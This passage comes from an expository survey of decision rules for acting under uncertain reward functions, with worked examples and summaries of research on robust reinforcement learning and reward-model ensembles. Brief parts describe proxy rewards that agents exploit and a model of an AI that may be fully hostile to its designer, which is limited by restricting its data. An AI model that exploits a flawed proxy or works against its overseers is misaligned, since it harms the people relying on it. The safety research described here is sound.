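| First answer 95.5%, third 4.5% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

Always giving the third answer has the highest proxy reward and the lowest guarantee. Its guarantee at the actual correlation, −2.19, is also its true score in these units. The mixture in the last row is the maximin policy at both values of r because its change in visit frequencies is almost exactly in the direction of the proxy.

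The correlation r determines how much the system relies on the proxy. At r = 1 the set contains only the proxy, and the penalty disappears. At r = 0 the negative of every member is also a member, so no policy has a guarantee above zero, and the reference policy does as well as any other in the worst case. This is the same collapse as before, except that the system falls back on the reference policy instead of inaction.

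#### Where the reference policy never goes

The conditions on R all constrain averages over the situations that the reference policy visits. In any other situation, R can take any value without affecting its mean, its standard deviation or its correlation with the proxy, so the set includes rewards that are arbitrarily low there. If a policy has any chance of entering such a situation, its worst-case value has no lower limit. In the formula, D is infinite because μ_ref, which is in the denominator, is zero for that situation.

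This is an extreme form of the robot's reaction to lava. It rules out good surprises completely and makes the reference policy's behavior very important. A reference policy that tries more things gives the system more room to improve, but someone has to be willing to let it try them.

#### Results in five environments

The main rival method is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan published in 2025. ORPO maximizes the proxy reward minus λ√D(π), where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. It penalizes every departure from the reference policy, including those that the proxy explains. Its penalty also increases much less as the proxy gets worse. With the proxy scaled as above and given a weight of one, the two methods' penalty coefficients are similar at r = 0.9 (0.48 for Liu and colleagues, 0.44 for ORPO), but at r = 0.1 they are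 about 10 and 1.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose control, a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes, and the training of a language model with a learned reward. Each task has a proxy with a known flaw. For example, the pandemic proxy omits political costs, and the tomato proxy gives the agent a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the table, the reference policy scores zero throughout, and the worst-case columns exclude situations that this policy never visits.

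| Environment | r | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policies have better worst cases in all five environments, often by a huge margin. They also beat the reference policy on true reward every time, while ORPO fell below it in the pandemic task. But ORPO earned more true reward than the max-min policies in three of the five environments. ORPO had one advantage in this comparison, because its designers chose its settings by looking at the true reward, which nobody could do in practice, whereas Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case return.

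Every worst-case figure in the table is negative. The reference policy's worst-case value is exactly zero, so it beats all the trained policies by the criterion they were trained on, and none of them can be the true maximin policy. The traffic figure of −268 implies a D of about 80,000, so the trained policy does at least some things tens of thousands of times as often as the reference policy, though those things may take up little of the trained policy's time. The improvements in true reward are real, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

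Part of the difficulty is that a neural network has to estimate the ratio of visit frequencies. When Liu and colleagues trained this network more thoroughly for ORPO, the ORPO policy's worst case improved from −27.5 to −8.8 in the glucose task. In the tomato task it improved to −1.1, better than the max-min policy's −1.4. The max-min policy enters unvisited situations about a third as often as the ORPO policy, but on these figures that gives it the better overall worst case only if rewards in those situations could be below about −13,500.

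#### Choosing the correlation

The results depend heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the language model. Only 13 of the 36 policies earned more true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic task, only the policies trained at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 did, and in the glucose task, none trained below r = 0.7 did. An exact max-min policy could fail to beat the reference policy only if the true reward lay outside the set, but inexact training may also explain these failures.

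They suggest estimating r from situations where someone has supplied the true reward. For example, with 100 labelled situations and an observed correlation of 0.5, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. The lower end is the cautious choice, since G rises with r for any policy whose expected proxy reward is positive. However, the labels must come from the reference policy's usual situations, so they provide no information about other situations.

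### Ways to avoid the collapse

A credence cut-off removes candidates whose probability falls below a threshold. In the table of plans with the unlikely fourth candidate, a cut-off of 0.05 removes that candidate, and the system picks the cautious plan C instead of doing nothing. A cut-off of 0.15 also removes u₃, and the system picks the boldest plan, A. The designer has to choose both the threshold and what counts as one candidate. If she splits u₃ into two nearly identical versions with half the weight each, a cut-off of 0.08 removes both, although it would have kept the original. Cut-offs on moral theories have the same problem.

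Sampling the set from a posterior leaves out improbable candidates at random. A candidate with a probability of 0.01 is missing from about 60 percent of samples of 50. If that candidate is the only one that penalizes lava, whether the robot is cautious about lava depends on the sample.

A plausibility penalty keeps every candidate but makes the unlikely ones count for less. The system maximizes

minᵢ [uᵢ(π) + cᵢ],

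where cᵢ is larger for less plausible candidates. Suppose cᵢ = 2 ln(1/wᵢ), which adds about 1.0 under u₁, 2.4 under u₂, 4.6 under u₃ and 9.2 under the fourth candidate. The lowest adjusted scores are then −5.4 for A, 7.6 for B, 5.0 for C and 1.0 for doing nothing, so the system picks B. No cut-off could produce this choice. But the multiplier of 2 is arbitrary. At 0 the system does nothing, and at 20 it picks A. The method also needs the weights that the designer hoped to do without, although moderate errors in them matter less, because only their logarithms enter the formula.

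Structural assumptions exclude candidates by their form instead of their probability. A second version of Liu and colleagues' method admits only rewards that are nonnegative weighted sums of known features. Policies trained this way had positive worst-case values over the smaller set, 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These guarantees depended on having the right features. When the researchers used the features of the true reward, some of which were missing in training, the values fell to −0.12 and −0.17. They left the glucose task out of this test because choosing among its many health measures would require medical knowledge.

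If each candidate objective measures a policy's improvement over a trusted default, the system departs from the default only for a plan that is at least as good as the default under every candidate. If the set is too large, the system follows the default, which may be much better than doing nothing. For example, a car that stops whenever its candidate rewards disagree is not safe on a motorway.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three defaults for their robot. Setting the score of the starting position to zero makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Using the average features from training makes it try to behave as it did in training. The third adjusts each candidate objective for how much reward is available under it overall. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps and a familiar kind of path was usually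 available. The researchers expect the right default to vary from one situation to another, so someone still has to judge whether the old behaviour suits the new setting.

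## Does the answer depend on how each objective is scaled?

Maximin can give different answers for two versions of the same preferences, because a utility function's zero point and unit can be chosen freely. For example, adding a constant to u₃ in the first section's table of plans can change which plan is best under maximin.

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Worst case | Worst case after adding 10 to u₃ | Worst case after adding 20 to u₃ |
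|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12 | 9 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 9 |
| Plan B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin picks C from the original scores, B after we add 10 to every plan's u₃ score, and A after we add 20. These additions don't change the order of the plans under u₃ or the gaps between them. Averaging picks A in all three cases, because adding 10 to u₃ raises every plan's average by 1.

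Designers can introduce a shift like this by accident. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the standard training method turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so the data cannot determine the constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum over several reward models is meaningless if their constants differ. Its remedy is a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

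The method fixes a unit, since a difference of 1 means people choose the better response about 73 percent of the time. But that unit measures how consistently people choose, and two groups can be equally consistent without caring equally about the result.

### Regret ignores the zero point but not the unit

Minimax regret uses only differences within each candidate objective, so a constant added to any candidate cancels out. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why this appeals to planners. A planner deciding how many power stations to build may consider a future in which homes switch to hydrogen heating. The hydrogen network would cost the same however many power stations she builds, so minimax regret ignores that cost, but a rule that minimizes the highest total cost lets it influence her decision.

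They also simulated choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, with random costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Minimizing the average directly would have given 0.325.

However, minimax regret, maximin and averaging all depend on the unit used for each objective. Dividing u₃ by ten reduces plan A's largest regret from 14 to 1.4, while B's stays at 3, so minimax regret switches from B to A. Doubling u₃ switches maximin from C to B, and tripling it switches averaging from A to B.

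### An option nobody chooses can reverse the choice

As plan D showed earlier, a new option can change which of the old ones minimax regret selects. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, a planner can carry out any combination of three projects, and their savings add up:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Project Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Project Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

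When X, Y and Z are all available, minimax regret selects Y alone. Without Z, it selects X and Y together. The choice changes because Y and Z together would save 4 in scenario 3, while X and Y save only 1, so X and Y have a regret of 3. Without Z, the most the planner could save in that scenario is 2, and the largest regret for X and Y falls to 1.

Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the single best under some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable alternative. For example, adding a plan that scores 26, −10 and −10 to the table makes the rule pick A. A's largest regret is then 14, compared with 17 for B and 19 for the new plan.

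An added option can change how minimax regret ranks the other options only if it is best under some candidate. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that adding a dominated option cannot change a minimax-regret choice. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes the rule harder to manipulate. For the plans in the table, this version picks B with or without the added plan.

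Minimax regret can even produce a cycle of pairwise rankings. Suppose three plans score (0, 2, 3), (3, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 0) under three candidate objectives. When the plans are compared two at a time, the second ranks above the first, the third above the second, and the first above the third.

Replacing the largest regret with some other summary of the regrets doesn't help. Anderson and Zachary consider any continuous rule that never favours an option for having more regret. They prove that if there are at least three options, and the rule's ranking of any two never depends on a third, then the rule is equivalent to averaging with some fixed weights.

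### Putting the candidates on a common scale

Several methods rescale the candidate objectives before comparing them. The table gives each plan's worst-case value under some of these methods, with means and variances taken over the four options.

| Scale | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Do nothing | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing scores 0 | −10 | 3 | 4 | 0 | C |
| Plan A scores 0 | 0 | −3 | −8 | −12 | A |
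| Plan B scores 0 | −13 | 0 | −5 | −9 | B |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | B |
| Equal variance, mean 0 | −1.67 | 0.38 | −0.49 | −1.45 | B |
| Equal variance, doing nothing scores 0 | −1.81 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0 | C |

#### Measuring from a default

Subtracting each candidate's score for a default policy removes the arbitrary constants. This assumes that the default is equally good under every candidate, or that only gains and losses relative to it matter. The choice of default then greatly affects the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if one of two actions scores zero under every candidate, a worst-case agent always takes it unless the other scores above zero under all of them. In the table, A and B each win when they are the default, and C would too.

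The unit still matters. With doing nothing as the default, doubling u₃ changes the choice from C to B. But changing the unit does not affect whether a plan beats the default under every candidate objective.

Subtraction can also remove useful information. *Poolwise* (2026) tests how well reward models select the most helpful responses from across many prompts. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt replaced 23 to 50 percent of the 454 selected responses. The replacements had helpfulness ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they displaced. The experiment used one reward model at a time, but subtraction would probably also lose information in a set of candidate objectives whose levels are informative.

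#### Scaling from 0 to 1

This method assumes that the best available option is equally good under every candidate and that the worst is equally bad. The best option always scores 1, so an option's regret is 1 minus its score, and maximin and minimax regret become the same rule.

That rule depends more on which plans are available than ordinary minimax regret does. Suppose someone adds a plan that scores 0, 0 and −100. Doing nothing dominates it, so nobody would choose it. But adding it widens the range of u₃ enough to raise plan A's rescaled score on u₃ from 0 to 0.87, and the system switches from B to the bolder plan A.

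Fixing the scores of two outcomes, instead of the scores of the best and worst available options, avoids this. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* fixes the scores of the lowest and highest possible payoffs. This assumes that going from the lowest payoff to the highest is worth the same under every candidate objective.

#### Equalizing variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for normalizing by variance, which takes every option into account, when averaging over people or moral theories. The aim is "equal say", meaning that candidates with equal weight should have equal influence. The paper rejects the 0-to-1 scale because it gives too much influence to candidates that sort all options into two classes, good and bad.

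Equalizing variance fixes the unit of each objective, which is enough for averaging. Maximin also requires a zero point for each objective, and the last two rows of the table show that whether it picks B or C depends on where zero is set.

Scaling by variance can also make the choice depend on how the plans are listed. With each candidate's mean set to zero, adding the disastrous plan does not change the choice of B. But listing plan A ten times makes the system pick A, because the copies pull each candidate's mean towards A's score. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists indifference to cloned options among its tests for scaling methods.

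The article on statistical normalization would use all the decisions a chooser might ever face, weighted by how likely she initially thought each option was. Copying an option then makes no difference if the copies split its probability. One decision can also matter more than another under a given candidate. The article concedes that people will often have little idea where an option falls in such a large distribution.

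Rescaling for each menu separately is easier but produces cycles. With only two options, the 0-to-1 method gives a 1 to the option each candidate objective ranks higher and a 0 to the other, so averaging with equal weights becomes a majority vote. The three plans that formed a cycle under minimax regret also form one under this vote, since the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

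Developers of image generators nonetheless rescale in this way. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) standardizes each reward over the group of images generated for one prompt, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does so over the current batch. If four images score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 on one reward, standardizing those scores gives almost the same result as standardizing 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a trivial difference can count as much as a large one.

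#### Comparing certainty equivalents

The remaining method expresses every score as an amount of some common good, usually money. Suppose each $1,000 is worth 1 point under u₁ and u₂ but half a point under u₃. In thousands of dollars, the u₃ scores of A, B and C become −20, 6 and 8, and maximin picks B. Adding a constant to u₃ or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change these figures, because the scores for sums of money change in the same way. Adding plans to the menu doesn't change them either.

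*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) uses certainty equivalents to avoid comparing utilities directly. In its example, someone isn't sure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 to her. If she goes by the lower dollar value, she would rather have $1.50 than the mug.

But she could measure everything in mugs. The $1.50 is then worth 1.5 mugs or 0.75 of a mug. Its lowest value is less than one mug, so she would rather have the mug. The method therefore assumes that one particular good is the right measure. Scores also become enormous under a candidate that gives that good little value. If $1,000 were worth only a hundredth of a point under u₃, plan A would count as a loss of a million dollars.

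### Are these comparisons arbitrary?

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the 0-to-1 scale is fair, because other scales are just as symmetrical. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalize the maximum and minimum instead of, say, the mean and the maximum. The table supports their doubts, since reasonable scales led to different plans. Even a scale with an intuitive meaning can involve an arbitrary choice. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* favours the gap between a candidate's best policy and a random policy, but acknowledges that "random policy" is not well defined.

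Averaging also depends on how each objective is scaled. Tripling u₃ has the same effect as tripling its weight, so a probability of 0.1 means little until someone has fixed the unit. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains language models on two rewards. When the rewards were added without rescaling, one dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. For three candidates, averaging needs two ratios between units, in addition to the weights. Maximin needs the same two ratios and two differences between zero points. A designer who adopts maximin because she distrusts her weights still has to compare the objectives' units and zero points.

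She can avoid them only by refusing to trade one candidate off against another. Dominance requires no common scale, but in the table of plans it rules out only the option of doing nothing. To choose among A, B and C, she has to judge how much a loss under one candidate matters compared with a gain under another.

Sometimes we can base that judgement on facts. Alice's two driving rules give the same score to every route that avoids lava. Those routes provide a common zero point and unit, and only the size of the lava penalty remains uncertain. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* mentions a similar possibility for moral theories, which might all assign the same stakes to some uncontroversial decision.

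When three people have different goals, there may be no common scale for comparing those goals, and the people may exaggerate their preferences once they know how the system will scale them. In that case, choosing a scale means deciding how much influence each person should have.

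## Are there rules between the average and the worst case?

Averaging relies entirely on the designer's weights, while maximin ignores them. For the three plans in the first section, averaging picks A, which scores −10 under u₃, and maximin picks C, which never scores above 4. Neither rule picks plan B, which does fairly well under every candidate, but several compromise rules can. Most of these rules start from a posterior (the candidates' probabilities after the designer accounts for the evidence) and give low scores more influence than averaging does.

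### Five compromises

Write wᵢ for the posterior probability of candidate i and uᵢ for the score it gives a policy. Each rule picks the policy with the highest value of one of these quantities:

- Percentile rule: the largest y such that the candidates with uᵢ ≥ y have a total probability of at least α. Bankers call this figure the value at risk.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): the mean score over the worst fraction q of the posterior.
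- Exponential soft-min: −(1/k) ln Σ wᵢ exp(−k uᵢ), where k is the strength.
- Variance penalty: the mean score minus c times the variance of the scores.
- Hurwicz's rule: η times the lowest score plus 1 − η times the highest. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951, and it uses no probabilities.

Each rule has a setting that controls how cautious it is. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rules choose among the plans as follows:

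| Rule | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | α up to 90% | never | α above 90% |
| CVaR | q above 53% | q from 15% to 53% | q below 15% |
| Soft-min | k below 0.055 | k from 0.055 to 2.3 | k above 2.3 |
| Variance penalty | c below 0.037 | c from 0.037 to 0.86 | c above 0.86 |
| Hurwicz | η below 0.19 | η from 0.19 to 0.83 | η above 0.83 |

With q = 20%, CVaR picks plan B. Since u₃ has a probability of 10%, it fills half of the tail, and the next-lowest score fills the other half. Plan A gets the average of −10 and 9, which is −0.5, plan B gets the average of 3 and 6, which is 4.5, and plan C gets 4. The soft-min picks A at a strength of 0.01, where A, B and C have values of 8.7, 7.5 and 4. It picks B at a strength of 1, where the values are −7.7, 5.2 and 4, and C at a strength of 3, where they are −9.2, 3.8 and 4.

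### A guarantee that ignores the worst cases

The percentile rule lets a designer make a promise, such as "this policy will score at least 9, with 90% confidence". In *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), Delage and Mannor presented it as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain model. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) adds that such a promise is useful in practice because, if the guaranteed score is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or switch to another strategy before deployment.

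At 90% confidence, the rule picks plan A. The −10 under u₃ falls in the 10% that the rule ignores, so the choice would be the same if that score were minus a million. At 91%, the rule has to count u₃, and it switches from the boldest plan to the most cautious one.

The rule can also discourage hedging. Suppose each of two plans scores 10 under every candidate except one, where it scores −10. The plans fail under different candidates, each with a probability of 8%. At 90% confidence, either plan alone has a value of 10, because the rule ignores its 8% chance of failure. A coin toss between the plans averages 0 under either bad candidate. Together, those candidates have a probability of 16%, too much to ignore, so the coin toss has a value of 0. CVaR with a 10% tail gives −6 for either plan alone and 0 for the coin toss, so it favours the hedge.

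This is also why the percentile rule is hard to compute. With 100 equally likely candidates and a 90% guarantee, the optimizer may ignore any ten of them. Each choice of ten leaves an ordinary maximin problem, but there are about 17 trillion choices. The general problem is NP-hard, but *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) shows that some forms can be solved efficiently. For example, if the rewards have a joint normal distribution, each policy's return is also normal, and the return it meets or exceeds with 90% probability is its mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. Maximizing that value is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard software handles well. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) derives the same type of program for some ways of describing uncertainty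 about the distribution itself.

### CVaR is a worst case with a limit

CVaR averages over the tail, so a worse disaster always lowers it once the tail includes that disaster. It is also itself a worst-case value, in which an adversary chooses new weights vᵢ for the candidates but can only move so far from the posterior:

CVaR = min Σ vᵢuᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ wᵢ/q and Σ vᵢ = 1.

With q = 20%, the adversary can multiply any candidate's probability by at most five. It can therefore put at most 0.5 on u₃, which gives the same −0.5, 4.5 and 4 as before. At q = 100%, it cannot change the probabilities, and the rule is averaging. If q is at most the smallest probability in the posterior, here 10%, the adversary can put all the probability on any one candidate, and the rule is maximin.

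CVaR is thus maximin over a smaller admissible set of weighted averages, whose weights stay reasonably close to the posterior. A designer can therefore choose the tail fraction by considering how far her posterior might be wrong. Choosing q = 20% assumes that it understates no candidate's probability by more than a factor of five.

CVaR also prevents a single far-fetched candidate from stopping the system. When the unlikely fourth candidate is included, maximin does nothing, but CVaR with a 20% tail still picks B, with a value of about 4.2.

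Because the limits on the weights are linear, duality turns the adversary's problem into a maximization, as it did for a polytope of rewards. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use this to compute the best policy by linear programming:

maximize σ − (1/q) Σ wᵢzᵢ
subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − μ · rᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and the conditions on μ.

Here μ is again the visit frequencies, σ is a cut-off score, and zᵢ is how far the policy falls short of the cut-off under candidate i. For plan B with a 20% tail, the best cut-off is 6. The plan falls short of it only under u₃, by 3, so the value is 6 − 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 4.5.

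### The soft-min and the price of pessimism

CVaR sets a hard limit on the adversary, while the soft-min lets it choose any weights v but adds a penalty to the average score. The penalty is 1/k times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between v and the posterior, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The adversary does best with vᵢ proportional to wᵢ exp(−k uᵢ). For plan B at a strength of 1, this raises the weight on u₃ from 0.1 to 0.86 and lowers the average score to 3.46. The penalty adds 1.69, which gives the soft-min's total of 5.15. If the adversary had to put all its weight on one candidate, the penalty would be (1/k) ln(1/wᵢ), and the rule would be the plausibility penalty from the section on choosing the set.

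Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply this formula to language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Developers often train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The paper replaces each answer's score with an "effective reward",

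r̃ = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

which is the soft-min with k = 1/β. As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean, and as β shrinks it approaches the minimum. For values in between, it expands into

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + further terms.

The remaining terms depend on the skewness and higher-order features of the score distribution. They vanish when the scores are normally distributed, so the variance penalty with c = 1/(2β) is exact in that case.

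For other distributions, the variance penalty can give badly wrong values. At k = 1 (c = 0.5), it gives plan A a value of −11.8, although A's score is never below −10. Hahami and colleagues point out that no set of weights on the candidates could justify such a value. The penalty also counts unexpectedly high scores as risk. A plan that scores 14, 4 and 4 is never worse than C, but it has a mean of 10 and a variance of 24, so at c = 0.5 the rule values it at −2 and picks C.

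Hahami and colleagues recommend setting c = 1/(2β), where β is the number that already controls how far training may move the language model from its starting point. A developer would then have one fewer number to choose, and loosening that limit would automatically increase the pessimism. But they acknowledge that the two uses of β are distinct and that they equate them for simplicity. The mathematics also doesn't determine whether to be pessimistic, since a Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives the formula with its signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the effective reward. The argument for pessimism is that training tends to push the language model toward the reward model's errors. The paper's main text reports no experiments testing the recommendation.

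Computing r̃ separately for each answer also lets the adversary choose different weights for each one, which is the defect of the per-action minimum discussed earlier.

#### Soft maximin in four small worlds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas argue in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021) that a maximin system with dozens of objectives would usually do nothing, because almost any action scores below zero on at least one of them. For example, if an action has an independent 10% chance of scoring below zero on each of 30 objectives, it has about a 96% chance of scoring below zero on at least one.

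Their remedy is to pass each objective's score x through a curve that exaggerates losses, and then add up the results. One version uses 1 − exp(−x) for both gains and losses. With equal weights, the sum ranks options exactly as the soft-min does at a strength of 1. Another version, which they call split-function exp-log loss aversion, keeps that curve for losses but uses ln(x + 1) for gains, so that large gains still count. If an action scores 1 on 29 objectives and −3 on the last, the first version gives it a total of −0.8 and rejects it, as maximin would, while the split version gives it 1.0 and accepts it.

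Smith and colleagues tested these curves in four grid worlds, each with one reward for doing the task and another for avoiding side effects. In one world, the agent has to get past two doors. Leaving them open takes 6 moves but incurs a penalty, closing them behind it takes 8, and walking around takes 10. In another, the agent carries bottles that break if it drops them, with a penalty of 50. They ran every test nine times, once with the original rewards and eight times with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They report that the split version learned faster than the existing method, which secures a minimum level of safety before pursuing the task.

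However, how cautious the soft rule is depends on the units of the rewards. Under the exponential curve, a loss of 50 counts as about −5 × 10²¹, while no gain can count for more than 1. With rewards on that scale, the soft rule is effectively maximin.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

Hurwicz's rule suits a designer who has no probabilities, but it ignores every score except the best and the worst. A plan that scores 12, −10 and −10 gets the same value as plan A, which scores 12, 9 and −10.

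Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, use the rule to decide how much discretion to give an AI that may share the designer's goal or pursue its exact opposite. The AI chooses which patients to treat. A successful treatment is worth 1, a harmful one −1 and no treatment 0. The designer knows what fraction of patients would benefit, but the AI is better able to identify them. The designer can limit the number of patients the AI treats and how informative its data are.

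Suppose that 4 in 9 patients would benefit, and that the designer puts a weight of η = 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI has perfect information and treats 4/9 of the patients, the value is 4/9 in the best case and −4/9 in the worst. The weighted value is −1/9, so treating nobody would be better. Now suppose the designer restricts the data so that at least a third of any group the AI can pick out would benefit, and allows it to treat one patient in six. An aligned AI can still treat only patients who benefit, for a value of 1/6. A hostile AI can at worst treat a group in which one third benefit and two thirds are harmed, for a value of −1/18. The weighted value is now 1/36, so using the AI is worthwhile.

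With unrestricted data, each unit of best-case gain comes with a unit of worst-case loss, so a designer with η above 1/2 always excludes the AI. The restriction raises the gain to three units for each unit of loss, because the AI can still identify patients who are sure to benefit but not patients who are sure to suffer harm. For a group in which most patients benefit, the designer should use the opposite restriction.

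The paper also finds that designers should rely on the AI most readily where the default decision is about as likely to be wrong as right. In its example, treatment helps 4/9 of younger adults, 7/10 of middle-aged patients and 1/10 of the oldest patients. In the model's solution for these numbers, a designer stops using the AI for the oldest group when η reaches 5/9, for the middle-aged group at 5/7 and for younger adults at 9/10.

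Hurwicz's rule gives weight to the best case, so it avoids the way maximin breaks down when the set contains both a reward and its negative. But η must then reflect both how likely the designer thinks misalignment is and how much she minds it. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the AI is either fully aligned or fully hostile, and leave partial alignment to future work.

### Experiments with learned rewards

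Brown and colleagues combine averaging and CVaR by maximizing

λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

The method is called BROIL, after the initials of its paper's title. With the tail set at 10%, it picks plan C of the three when λ is below 0.22, plan B when λ is between 0.22 and 0.90, and plan A when λ is above 0.90.

Their first test uses no demonstrations. A factory can replace a machine's parts or let them age, which costs little on average but carries a growing risk of a very large cost. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set the tail at 1%. The averaging policy never replaced parts. The pure CVaR policy always replaced them in the last of the four stages of ageing, and sometimes in the second and third. Policies between the two gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail.

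In the second test, the system saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator stayed on white squares, which did not show how bad red squares were. The most cautious policy depended on how Brown and colleagues measured performance. When they measured improvement over the demonstrator, it avoided red completely. When they measured total return, it took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might be bad too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them.

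BROIL beat an older maximin method and a risk-neutral method on both average return and CVaR, but Brown and colleagues calculated these figures over the same posterior that BROIL optimizes. When λ is strictly between 0 and 1, no other policy can score higher than an exact solution on both measures. The result therefore shows that the older methods optimize a different objective, not that BROIL does better under the true reward.

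#### Scaling up with policy gradients

The linear program needs a full list of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted the method to neural networks. At each step of training:

1. The system runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. It scores the recordings under every candidate reward, so it needs no additional runs.
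3. It finds the cut-off σ and marks the candidates in the tail.
4. It adjusts the policy to improve a weighted sum of the rewards, in which a candidate outside the tail has weight λwᵢ and one inside it has wᵢ(λ + (1 − λ)/q).

Under plan A, with λ = 0.5 and a 10% tail, the weight on u₃ rises from 0.1 to 0.55, while the weights on u₁ and u₂ fall to 0.3 and 0.15.

The most informative tests compare this method with Bayesian REX, which learns a posterior from people's preferences between demonstrations and then maximizes the average reward. Javed and colleagues used the same kind of posterior, so the two methods differ mainly in their decision rule.

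| Task | Measure | Averaging | Mean and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm | Steps in a possibly harmful area | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The rubbish-collecting robot had only three comparisons to learn from. Its average reward gave about equal weight to picking up rubbish and to being in the permitted area, so it could get a high reward by doing very little. Many candidates in the posterior gave a negative weight to being in the permitted area. A policy that also had to do well under those candidates could not rely on staying there, and it collected five times as much rubbish as a policy optimized only for the average reward. Caution about the objective therefore improved performance on the task as well as safety. In an Atari boxing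 game, the new method landed about 24 more punches than it took, while no competing method had a margin above 2.

The robot-arm results are less certain because they come from three training runs, and the number of steps at the target varied by 60 to 70 between tests. Javed and colleagues report λ values of 0.8 for rubbish, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for boxing. The rubbish and boxing values are the best ones for those tasks, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose λ this way.

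Training became unstable when nearly all the weight was on the tail. In a navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0, which optimizes only CVaR, had a lower CVaR and a lower average return than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect the instability arises because a candidate's weight changes abruptly when it enters or leaves the tail. But they got similar results with a version of the soft-min, which has no such jumps, so the jumps may not be the whole explanation.

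### How much depends on the tail

In that navigation task, the robot could cross rough ground with an unknown effect on its reward. The effect was −500 with a probability of 5%, −40 with 5%, 0 with 20%, 40 with 30% and 50 with 40%. Crossing averaged 5 points over all outcomes, but −270 over the worst 10%. Moving one percentage point of probability from 50 to −500 would change the overall average from 5 to −0.5. The average therefore also depends on the tail when a disaster is large enough, but it doesn't show a designer how close the decision was.

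CVaR always depends on the tail, which samples often represent poorly. Suppose a designer draws 50 candidates from the posterior on u₁, u₂ and u₃, and applies CVaR with a 20% tail. On average, five of the 50 will be u₃, and the rule picks B. But it picks C if seven or more are u₃, and A if at most one is. About 23% of such samples lead to C and 3% to A, so roughly one designer in four would get the wrong plan by chance. With 2,000 draws, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments, this would almost never happen. But the 1% tail in their factory test contained only 20 of those draws.

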